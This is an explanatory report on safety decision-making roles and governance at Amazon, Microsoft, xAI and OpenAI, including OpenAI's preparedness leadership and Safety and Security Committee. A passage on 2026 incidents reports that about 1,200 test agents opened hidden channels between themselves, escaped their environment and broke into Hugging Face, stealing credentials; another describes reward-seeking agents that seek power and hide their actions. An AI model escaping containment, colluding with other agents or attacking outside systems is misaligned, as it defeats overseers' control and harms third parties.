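The decision on Ergo was also harder to reverse than most, because Amazon released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download and alter. A company can add filters to a model that runs on its own servers, or switch it off, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

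It is unconfirmed whether DeSantis took part in approving Ergo. It is also unconfirmed whether Ergo crossed a danger threshold, which would trigger the special report. If it did not, the framework requires only that somebody review the test results "during launch processes".

Pieter Abbeel, an AI researcher who joined Amazon in 2024, is closer to the daily work of building models. GeekWire reported that he began leading the frontier model research team within the AGI organisation when DeSantis took over. Amazon's Frontier Model Research group wrote the announcement of Ergo. Abbeel's rank is unconfirmed, and the phrase "SVP for the model development team" fits DeSantis better.

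The people who test Amazon's models may work for the unit that builds them. A group called Amazon Nova Responsible AI wrote *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, the company's risk assessment of one of its larger models. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* describes a scientist on the "AGI RAI team", where RAI stands for responsible AI. These names suggest, but do not prove, that at least some safety staff are in the AGI organisation. If so, a tester who found a dangerous result would report it to the head of their own organisation and two people outside it.

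Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two outside assessments of Nova Premier. The firm Nemesys Insights assessed whether the model could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and METR assessed its ability to automate AI research. Amazon would have found it hard to quietly ignore a bad result from either. The report also describes a central Responsible AI Governance team that works with similar teams across the company on policy and compliance. It does not name the team's leader or mention any power to stop a release.

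Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year. It is unconfirmed whether it had replaced the 2025 version by December 2026.

### Microsoft's executive officers

Microsoft is the only one of the four companies that assigns the final decision to people it describes as responsible for governing AI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's document on its legal duties, updated the first version from February 2025, partly to fit new laws. The list of changes does not mention the decision-makers.

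Microsoft first tests its most advanced models for general skills such as reasoning and software engineering. A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment and a grade of low, medium, high or critical for dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft can release a model graded low or medium with appropriate safeguards. If the grade is high or critical, staff must add protections and retest the model until the grade falls to medium or below.

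Staff then send the results and a recommendation to "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)". In the recommendation, staff must argue that the safeguards work and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers make the final decision, and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

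Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD describes the governance programme as a company-wide system for measuring and managing AI risks. Judging by the wording alone, the officers in charge of it appear to be overseers, and Microsoft separates the people who approve AI systems from those who build them better than Meta or Amazon does.

However, the wording means an executive could share responsibility for the governance programme and also be responsible for AI products. In US securities law, an "executive officer" can be the head of a principal business unit, and Microsoft may be using the term in that sense. Outsiders can't rule out this overlap without knowing who the executives are.

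Delegation is the larger gap. The framework places no limit on who can act as a delegate, so an officer could pass the decision to somebody in the unit that built the model. Microsoft already restricts who can make a smaller decision. The internal experts who decide whether to bring in outside evaluators must be "independent from the model development team". Applying the same requirement to delegates would close the gap.

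The framework mentions one individual post, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews any change to Microsoft's practices under the framework before the company adopts it. The officer therefore influences the rules but has no stated part in deciding on a particular model, unless the officer is also one of the Executive Officers or a delegate.

Natasha Crampton and Sarah Bird are the executives most closely associated with responsible AI at Microsoft. It is unconfirmed whether Crampton was the Chief Responsible AI Officer when Microsoft revised the framework, whether either of them has approved a release as an officer or delegate, and what product duties, if any, they had in 2026. Their association with responsible AI is not enough to list them as holders of a safety decision role.

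In its response to the British AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) also described a Deployment Safety Board, shared with OpenAI, that would review frontier models before release. The 2026 framework does not mention the board. It is unconfirmed whether the board still existed by then, who sat on it, or whether it could block a release.

Microsoft's framework mainly covers models that it builds itself. It also covers another developer's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A model that OpenAI builds and Microsoft sells with only light changes would apparently go through Microsoft's general AI governance instead. A joint board would cover such a model, but if the board has lapsed, the main safeguard is OpenAI's own decision chain.

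Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough, but it does not specify who would order the pause. The framework is subject to "independent internal audit and board oversight", and employees can report concerns anonymously. Auditors can check whether the officers followed the procedure, but usually after the officers have decided.

### xAI's risk owners

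xAI began with a promising idea. In a draft framework dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to appoint "risk owners", people responsible for reducing particular dangers. As an example, it suggested one for weapons of mass destruction, one for cyberattacks and one for loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer direct or shut down.

Dividing the work this way could combine a council's range of expertise with a single officer's clear accountability. But under the draft, an owner had a duty to reduce a risk without any stated power to stop a release because of it.

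xAI promised a new version within three months and took six. The finished *Risk Management Framework*, which xAI (2025) issued on 20 August, kept the general approach of "designating risk owners" but dropped the example of one for each area. After that, a reader could not tell whether xAI had three owners, or ten, or one person covering everything.

In the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of 31 December, xAI (2025) also made the owners responsible for watching for serious incidents and for "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation". The audits gave them a part in overseeing the company's safety process, which was enough to make the post a safety decision role. But the owners would be auditing a process in which they did much of the work, so an owner who had neglected a risk would be poorly placed to discover the neglect.

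The latest known version, which xAI (2026) put into effect six months later, on 30 June 2026, no longer includes audits among the risk owners' duties. It mentions risk owners only in its section on incidents, where they still have to reduce risks and watch for emergencies. The two-sentence section on governance refers to "internal governance structures and practices" without describing any of them.

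None of these versions names the person who approves a release. Under the June framework, xAI will go ahead with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but the framework does not assign that decision to anyone. The risk owners may take part, or the decision may belong entirely to the managers who build Grok, xAI's main model.

The omission matters more in 2026 than it did in 2025, because xAI has removed the two numerical limits it published in its August and December frameworks. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. These limits were not strict, particularly the second, and xAI allowed that the benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh a bad score. But an outsider who knew a model's scores could have checked whether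 it met the limits.

The June version replaces the numerical limits with risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The change is reasonable in some respects, since a single test can mislead and the new process uses more kinds of evidence, including attacks by human experts and the reliability of the tests. It also covers more dangers than the old limits did. But xAI doesn't say who makes the overall judgment.

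By then xAI was part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Swift (2026) reported on 21 May 2026, in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, that SpaceX had described a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok in a filing for its planned share sale. The June framework came out in the name of xAI LLC and gives no role to SpaceX's managers or directors. It is unconfirmed whether the risk owners changed posts after the merger or now report to someone at SpaceX.

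Musk founded xAI and runs SpaceX, so he could presumably settle any dispute over a release. The person making the final decision would then also be in charge of building the model, as at Meta. xAI's framework does not give Musk or any other executive a formal part in the decision.

The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has advised xAI, but the governance sections of its frameworks do not assign any decision to an adviser. Advising the company would therefore not count as holding a safety decision role, however influential the advice. It is unconfirmed whether Hendrycks was still advising xAI after it joined SpaceX.

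It is also unconfirmed whether any of the risk owners has left xAI. The June framework does not require xAI to announce a departure or fill the post within a set time.

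## 2025: OpenAI's head of preparedness steps down

On 14 April 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela disclosed on LinkedIn that he was no longer OpenAI's head of preparedness. He wrote that he had joined a team working on healthcare uses of AI three weeks earlier, and described himself as "an intern". OpenAI had not announced the change. The next day, it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Candela had led the work on that document, which assigns no duties to a head of preparedness.

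### Candela's move and later posts

Counting back from the post puts the move at about 24 March, but Stackforce's copy of Candela's career profile dates it to April. The exact day is not public. Candela had publicly held the role for about eight months.

Candela presented the move as a return to building things. It had been 11 years since his last commit (a saved change to shared code), and management had taken him further from hands-on work. Nothing on record contradicts his account, so his case looks different from that of Aleksander Madry, whom OpenAI removed. But the first two heads of preparedness both left for work on models or their uses, and OpenAI was not the first to make either move public.

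An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, the newsletter that broke the story, that Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new framework and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). It is unconfirmed whether he was involved afterwards.

On the health team, Candela helped write HealthBench, a test of how well and how safely language models handle realistic conversations about health. The internship lasted about three months. In June 2025 he became OpenAI's head of recruiting. By 6 July he was publicly attacking Meta for making OpenAI staff job offers that expired within hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Head of Recruiting says Meta's hiring tactics "reek of desperation"* (2025). The profile says he ran recruiting until February 2026 and then returned to a technical job. None of these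 later posts is a safety decision role.

### Sandhini Agarwal takes the chair

The spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had recently restructured its safety organisation and put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" (SAG). Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months. She was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. Several teams now shared the rest of the preparedness work, such as testing models and building safeguards.

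Going by those dates, Agarwal took over around mid-February, about five weeks before Candela moved. If Candela had chaired SAG until then, as the profile implies, he gave up the chair before he stopped leading the team. OpenAI's statement for the Paris summit, dated 7 February, still describes one preparedness team that identifies, forecasts and measures catastrophic risks, so the company probably divided up the team's work after that.

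Agarwal's other duties while chairing the group are unconfirmed. The Org's undated profile, *Sandhini Agarwal*, describes her as an AI policy researcher who joined OpenAI in January 2020 and worked on the Deployment Planning team. She led the bias analysis for the GPT-3 language model, developed OpenAI's first content filter and researched safety evaluations. That experience is useful for judging whether a model is ready for release. If she was still planning deployments in 2025, though, she was also advising on whether they should go ahead.

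It is also unclear how long Agarwal was due to serve. The spokesperson said the leadership rotates, with one-year terms, which would have ended Agarwal's first term in about February 2026. Under the framework, members serve one-year terms, but the chair is only expected to rotate. It is unconfirmed whether Agarwal stayed on after that February, and the framework doesn't name the chair or any other member.

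### The group's rules in the new framework

OpenAI's leaders still appoint SAG's members and chair, but the 2025 text no longer calls for consulting the board first. The leaders can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. The chair still makes any final decision the group needs.

In 2023 the Preparedness team was responsible for maintaining the framework. OpenAI has since expanded SAG's remit to include overseeing the framework's design, implementation and observance, "in partnership with the safety organization leader". SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework and recommends longer-term safety investments for future models.

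As in the Heron example, SAG judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and, if so, whether its safeguards are good enough for release. It may ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence but doesn't have to.

SAG has a lot of discretion in judging safeguards, because it has to account for the danger that other companies' models already pose. If a rival released a model that was just as capable in biology but had weak filters, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, provided that it said so publicly, stayed more protective than the rival, and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. SAG would have to estimate the rival's safeguards and the added risk, mostly from public evidence.

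OpenAI must document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. This makes it slightly harder for the leaders to reject SAG's advice quietly, because staff could find out.

SAG also no longer covers persuasion, one of the original risk areas, which the new framework leaves to other policies (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI argued that persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and do not meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

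*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". It pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI has in mind, so the critic's argument is stronger. Since April 2025, the framework has not required SAG to assess a model whose only alarming ability is manipulation.

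### Was the decision more independent?

The spokesperson defended the new arrangement by saying that one-year terms in the group would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". A better argument, which the company did not make, is that if Candela had held both jobs, making Agarwal chair restored a second opinion on the tests.

The chief executive still made the final decision, which the board could reverse, and OpenAI's leaders still chose the people who gave the advice. A group's advice is also less protected than it might seem, because anyone who wanted a different recommendation would only need to persuade the chair.

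The larger change was in who brought the test evidence together. A head of preparedness could delay a release by insisting that the tests were unfinished. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI requires a Capabilities Report on each model but doesn't specify who writes it. When several teams each run part of the testing, someone who thinks the biology test is weak can raise that concern but may not know that the cyber team has the same worry about its own test. Someone in Safety Systems, the department responsible for this work, may have combined the teams' findings, but OpenAI did not name anyone who did.

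Critics worried more about secrecy and weaker commitments than about the group's design. Obsolete argued that OpenAI's formal structure mattered more now that so many safety leaders had left or changed jobs, and that the structure was becoming less transparent. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was "overall happy" with the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He meant its earlier promise to test versions of a model given extra training in a dangerous field such as bioengineering. The framework largely supports his claim, because it mentions such training only as an example of what testers should do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights.

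The Financial Times had reported a week earlier that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson replied that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and referred Obsolete to the new framework. That was a poor answer, because the framework sets no minimum time for testing.

On the day of Candela's post, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Under the framework OpenAI published the next day, SAG makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the rules cover a model. It is unconfirmed whether the group considered GPT-4.1. If it did, outsiders had no way to learn its conclusion or reasoning.

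SAG's advice probably became more independent of the people who ran the tests, but no more independent of the chief executive. OpenAI also gave up having one known person answerable for the evidence. For an outsider deciding how far to trust a release, that loss probably outweighed the gain in independence.

### Ten months without a named head

OpenAI had no publicly named head of preparedness from about 24 March 2025 until early 2026, when Sam Altman announced that the company had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). The gap lasted about ten months, longer than either Madry or Candela had publicly held the job.

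The work continued, but little is known about who led it. Agarwal ran the governance side, at least at first. Tejal Patwardhan had managed much of the team's daily work under Candela, but it is unconfirmed whether that continued. Johannes Heidecke, who became head of Safety Systems after Lilian Weng left, may have been responsible for the testing by default, though this is an inference from the organisation chart.

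Even the team's status is uncertain. The spokesperson's description in April suggests that OpenAI had broken up the team. But OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, an undated job listing, calls the Preparedness team "an important part" of Safety Systems. Perhaps a smaller team survived under the old name, or OpenAI re-formed it later in the year.

As far as anyone outside could tell, the post that had been at the centre of OpenAI's first framework was empty for most of 2025, the year in which judging safeguards became a practical problem. In April OpenAI had written that its models' own limitations had so far kept them safe in the areas it tracked, and that it would soon have to rely on safeguards instead. By December it was warning that some of its upcoming models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk.

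Few outsiders seem to have noticed. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025), which reported on the search for a new head, named Madry as the previous head and did not mention Candela.

### The December advertisement

OpenAI posted the job on 18 December 2025, according to a job board's copy of OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* (2025). Altman publicised it on X on 27 December, writing that models were "starting to present some real challenges" and that OpenAI needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse their abilities. He wanted someone to work out how to give advanced tools to defenders of computer systems without also helping attackers, how to release biological capabilities, and how to gain confidence that systems able to improve themselves were safe to run. He warned that the job would be stressful.

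Rogelberg also listed users' mental health among the harms the new head would work on. The advertisement does not mention mental health, and under the framework, other parts of the company are responsible for the emotional effects of OpenAI's products.

The new role recombined much of the work that OpenAI had distributed in the spring. In its advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, OpenAI sought a "directly responsible leader" for capability tests, threat models (accounts of how particular harms could come about) and safeguards. The new head would lead a "small, high-impact team", guide the interpretation of test results, make sure those results fed directly into launch decisions, and refine the framework as new risks appeared.

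The new head of preparedness would not run governance, which the advertisement lists among the functions the head would work with. The advertisement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and gives the head no power to approve or refuse a release. Having someone other than the head of testing chair SAG preserves the separation between the two roles that began with Agarwal. But the head would also oversee the safeguards, and someone who has spent months getting a filter ready is not the ideal person to report that it doesn't work, so SAG would have to catch any failure the head did not report.

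The advertisement doesn't name a manager, but the new head would most likely report to the leader of Safety Systems (Heidecke, if he still held that post). That would put the role one level below the chief executive's direct reports, although Altman's personal appeal for applicants suggests that he meant to take an interest.

OpenAI gave a single figure for the base salary, $555,000, plus equity and performance-related bonuses. High pay helps to attract somebody with other options, who can more easily quit over a bad decision. But equity gives the head a financial reason not to delay products, since its value depends on their success. The job was "at-will", a standard term at American companies that generally allows either side to end the employment at any time. OpenAI offered no special protection for a head of preparedness who delivered unwelcome results.

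## October 2025 to 2026: who sits on OpenAI's safety committee after the restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained written terms for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) two months before the company advertised for a new head of preparedness. The board had created the committee in 2024 and could have changed or abolished it without outside approval. The new terms require OpenAI to preserve the committee's power to stop a release and to give it a chair who does not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter has been chair since the terms took effect. The only known new member is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined in September 2026.

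### The states' terms

OpenAI had long been a nonprofit that ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary. On 28 October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation held only 26% of the Group's shares when the restructuring closed, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure* it appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions before agreeing not to object.

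The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit, so the Group's board cannot dissolve it or choose its members. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within every risk threshold. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among Delaware's conditions.

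The attorneys general's terms give the committee itself the power to halt a release, so it can act without the full board. OpenAI had left this unclear in 2024. The clause about thresholds also extends the committee's reach beyond the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks. For example, the committee could hold back a chatbot that manipulated its users even if the chatbot passed every test in those areas. Kolter seems to read the remit broadly too. In a November 2025 interview with O'Brien, he counted the effect of AI models on people's mental health as part of it.

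In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, pointed out that the framework had not been updated since April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment.

Under California's memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the Group is also to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that first set out the committee's authority. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI also has not explained what it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders do not know which actions need the committee's approval.

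This uncertainty matters most for models still in training or testing. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure either state mentions is halting a release. The public documents don't make clear whether the approval right might let the committee stop a training run.

OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It cannot end the memorandum without the state's consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, which fits the memorandum's wording. However, OpenAI can no longer withdraw those powers without first notifying the state.

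### Kolter's seat and the overlapping directors

The SSC's chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the Group. Since 28 October 2025, Kolter, the chair, has had the right to attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He also receives the information the Group's directors regularly get, and any additional information they see on safety and security.

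Under this arrangement, Kolter does not have to approve a launch plan as a company director and then judge its safety as chair. But he also cannot vote against a plan that would later put the safety staff under pressure. His right to information depends on what reaches the Group's board, so he too would miss a problem that staff fail to report to the board.

The states secured a committee chair from outside the Group's board, but the published terms do not stop the Foundation's board from replacing Kolter with another director who has no seat at the Group. In June 2026 seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive whose release decisions the committee reviews.

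The other three members in October 2025, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, served on both boards. The committee's voting rules are not public. If a simple majority decides, these three could have outvoted Kolter.

OpenAI chose this overlap deliberately, explaining on its structure page that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. Two boards with different members could easily end up in a fight like that of November 2023, and a director who knows the company's plans may find it easier to spot a rushed launch. But the committee matters most when the mission and commercial success conflict, and it would then help to have members who had not spent the previous quarter working on the company's finances.

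The states address the conflict mainly by requiring the Group's directors and the SSC's members to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. A director who votes for an expensive delay can therefore cite the company's charter if an investor objects. The rule constrains a director who votes against a delay less, because outsiders can't tell whether the director considered stockholders' interests. California also requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, which the Group's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

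Reactions to the deal were mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, a California news organisation, asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The critics' relief was therefore reasonable on the narrow question of the SSC.

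### Paul Christiano joins

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer at the Group, like Kolter.

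Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, where he has worked on testing frontier models. Axios described this job in the past tense, but the Foundation used the present tense and announced recusals that make sense only if he is keeping it. At CAISI, he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all evaluations of models, whichever company made them.

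Christiano's recusals are broad and address the most obvious conflict of interest. While he helps govern OpenAI, he will not test its models or its rivals' models for the government. CAISI therefore loses his help on the work he knows best.

The Foundation announced no matching rule for his work on the SSC. At CAISI, he may have seen confidential test results on competitors' models, and the committee may have to decide matters in which the government has an interest. It is unconfirmed how he would handle either case, or whether he still holds any OpenAI equity from his earlier job.

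The Foundation described Christiano as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The same day, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Christiano's argument has two parts. The first is that AI may soon automate AI research, with each improvement producing more and better automated researchers. He thinks that if this feedback loop is strong enough, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate its research within 18 months. Christiano's estimate ranged from several months to several years.

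The second part concerns how companies train AI agents. Developers reward agents for succeeding at tasks, and an agent that learns to pursue reward above all might seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggested this possibility was more than theoretical. A sudden acceleration would make such agents harder to correct and a failure much more damaging.

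He put the overall risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. That leaves 11 percentage points for the second and third years, so he evidently expects the danger to grow. He presented the figures as his personal belief and a rough indication of the size of the problem, and did not claim to have a model that could produce precise estimates.

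The statement bears on his independence because outsiders can hold him to it. He listed "slowing development as necessary" among the steps that developers can take alone, so he would have to explain himself if he approved a model with weak safeguards. But he joined because he thinks OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and somebody who believes that might accept a few bad decisions to keep his seat for later ones.

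### Did the appointment meet the states' condition?

Each attorney general had asked OpenAI to name, within a year, a second director who, like the SSC's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not yet named one. OpenAI's two most recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Christiano was appointed seven weeks before the 28 October deadline.

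According to Delaware's published summary, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the Group's board. The appointment meets that condition as summarized, because Kolter and Christiano are two such directors.

California's wording is less clear, because it requires "at least one current" director of the nonprofit to serve only there. Christiano qualifies if "current" means a director when the deadline arrives, but not if it means a director on the date of the memorandum, since he joined the board almost a year later. OpenAI's structure page supports the memorandum-date reading. On it, OpenAI promises that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which describes someone giving up a seat at the Group.

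The stricter reading would have done more for independence, because it would have removed an existing director from the company's board. Appointing Christiano added an outsider but did not change the overlap among the others. The Foundation wrote that his appointment "builds on" the commitments to the attorneys general, but did not say that it fulfilled one. It is unconfirmed whether California has accepted the appointment as sufficient, or whether another director left the Group's board before the deadline.

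### Members in December 2026

The SSC probably had five members in December 2026, judging by the latest dated sources. No membership list from that month is public. The evidence is strongest for Kolter and Christiano. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which was written partly with AI, placed D'Angelo and Nakasone on the committee in June. It described Seligman as a director without mentioning the SSC.

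| Member | On the committee since | Position at OpenAI Group | Latest dated evidence of committee seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024; chair since September 2024 | Non-voting observer | September 2026 |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Director | June 2026 |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director | June 2026 |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Director | September 2024; still on the Foundation's board in June 2026 |
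| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Non-voting observer | September 2026 |

It is unconfirmed whether Vélez or Vince also joined the committee. If they did not, directors of the Group still held three of the five seats and could outvote the two observers, Kolter and Christiano. But the observers would now need only one of those directors for a majority, whereas Kolter alone had needed two. The committee also had more than one AI researcher for the first time since the staff members left in 2024, so the other directors no longer had to rely on Kolter alone for a technical opinion from outside management.

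### How the committee has used its power

The best public evidence that the SSC has used its power is still Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit, about two formal requests for a delay. Weissman's criticism therefore looks too strong now, at least if either request came from a concern for the mission that management did not already share.

The identities of these models are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check what worried the committee or what OpenAI changed. The states' terms let the SSC "require" safety measures, but Kolter spoke of requesting delays, both in O'Brien's interview and in court. He may have chosen the word out of politeness. The committee may also never have had to issue an order, in which case its strongest power is untested.

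The best-known delay at OpenAI, to Astra in August 2026, came too late to be one of the two. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the decision to the requirements of the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) quoted chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, a manager, on the need to be "extremely confident" that OpenAI could measure its new models' capabilities. It is unconfirmed whether the SSC asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it.

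The committee may also have approved Astra's release in September. Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, states that the SSC makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. If that is right, the committee approved the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical and has not publicly explained why.

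### The 2026 incidents

The SSC faces its hardest questions over a failure that happened before any release. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, whose account is based largely on OpenAI's own reports, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

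OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

The committee's power to halt releases was of little use here because the models were still in testing. Its authority over development could have mattered, but only if someone had told its members about the earlier escapes, and it is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee the company's investigation of the incident. That role would be awkward if the committee's members had been warned and let the tests continue.

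Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, according to Сизов. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety. It is unconfirmed whether he or the committee has made a statement since. Christiano's remark about what the incidents suggest, written on his own account the day he joined, is the closest thing to a statement from a member.

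Confidentiality may make managers franker with directors, and it can keep details of a security failure from the next attacker. But the committee could say whether it had known of the earlier escapes without revealing anything an attacker could use. Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the SSC has so far offered very little of either.

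### Staff, and who pays for them

Critics also doubt that five part-time directors can supervise a company of OpenAI's size. When the terms came out in 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Ten months later Calvin co-signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public sign that the committee had hired any. By then the Foundation had hired a finance chief, an operations director and people to run its grants, but it still had no chief executive.

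The Foundation can afford to staff the SSC, since its stake in the Group was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. California's memorandum also requires the Group to lend the Foundation employees and technology free of charge, within reason, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC's lack of known staff therefore looks like a choice by that board, most of whose members are also directors of the Group, which would have to supply the help. Borrowed employees would know the models well, but they would eventually return to managers whose work they had been checking.

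Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics more reason to worry in the Musk trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer was accurate about research, but it left out the SSC, which has responsibility for safety and gets its authority from the nonprofit.

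The members have replied briefly. Kolter testified that management had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and the company's leaders took the risks. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

OpenAI could say more in its report on progress toward the mission, which California's terms require the Group to publish at least once a year. The first was therefore due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use it to disclose when the SSC had delayed or changed a release, what staff the SSC had, and when it learned of the failures that led to the Hugging Face attack. Whether OpenAI has published the report is unconfirmed.

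## 2026: OpenAI hires a head of preparedness, then reorganises the team

In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic, where he had worked on AI safety, to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. Nobody had publicly held the post for about ten months before that. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but in its denial it described research leaders who all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, and did not mention Scandinaro.

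### Scandinaro's appointment

Sam Altman announced the appointment on X. According to The Decoder, he called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was little time to prepare. His exact job at Anthropic is unconfirmed.

His duties were presumably those OpenAI had advertised in December, which covered capability tests, threat models and safeguards but not the power to approve or refuse a release. He probably reported to Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems. Altman's plan to work with the new head of preparedness suggests that he could also go directly to the chief executive. Such access helps a safety officer, but it depends on the chief executive's continued interest.

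Scandinaro was the first head of preparedness hired from outside OpenAI. Aleksander Madry had been at the company for about six months when it announced his role, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela for about four. A newcomer has no old test results to defend, which is an advantage when judging evidence, but he has to learn from the existing staff which tests are weak.

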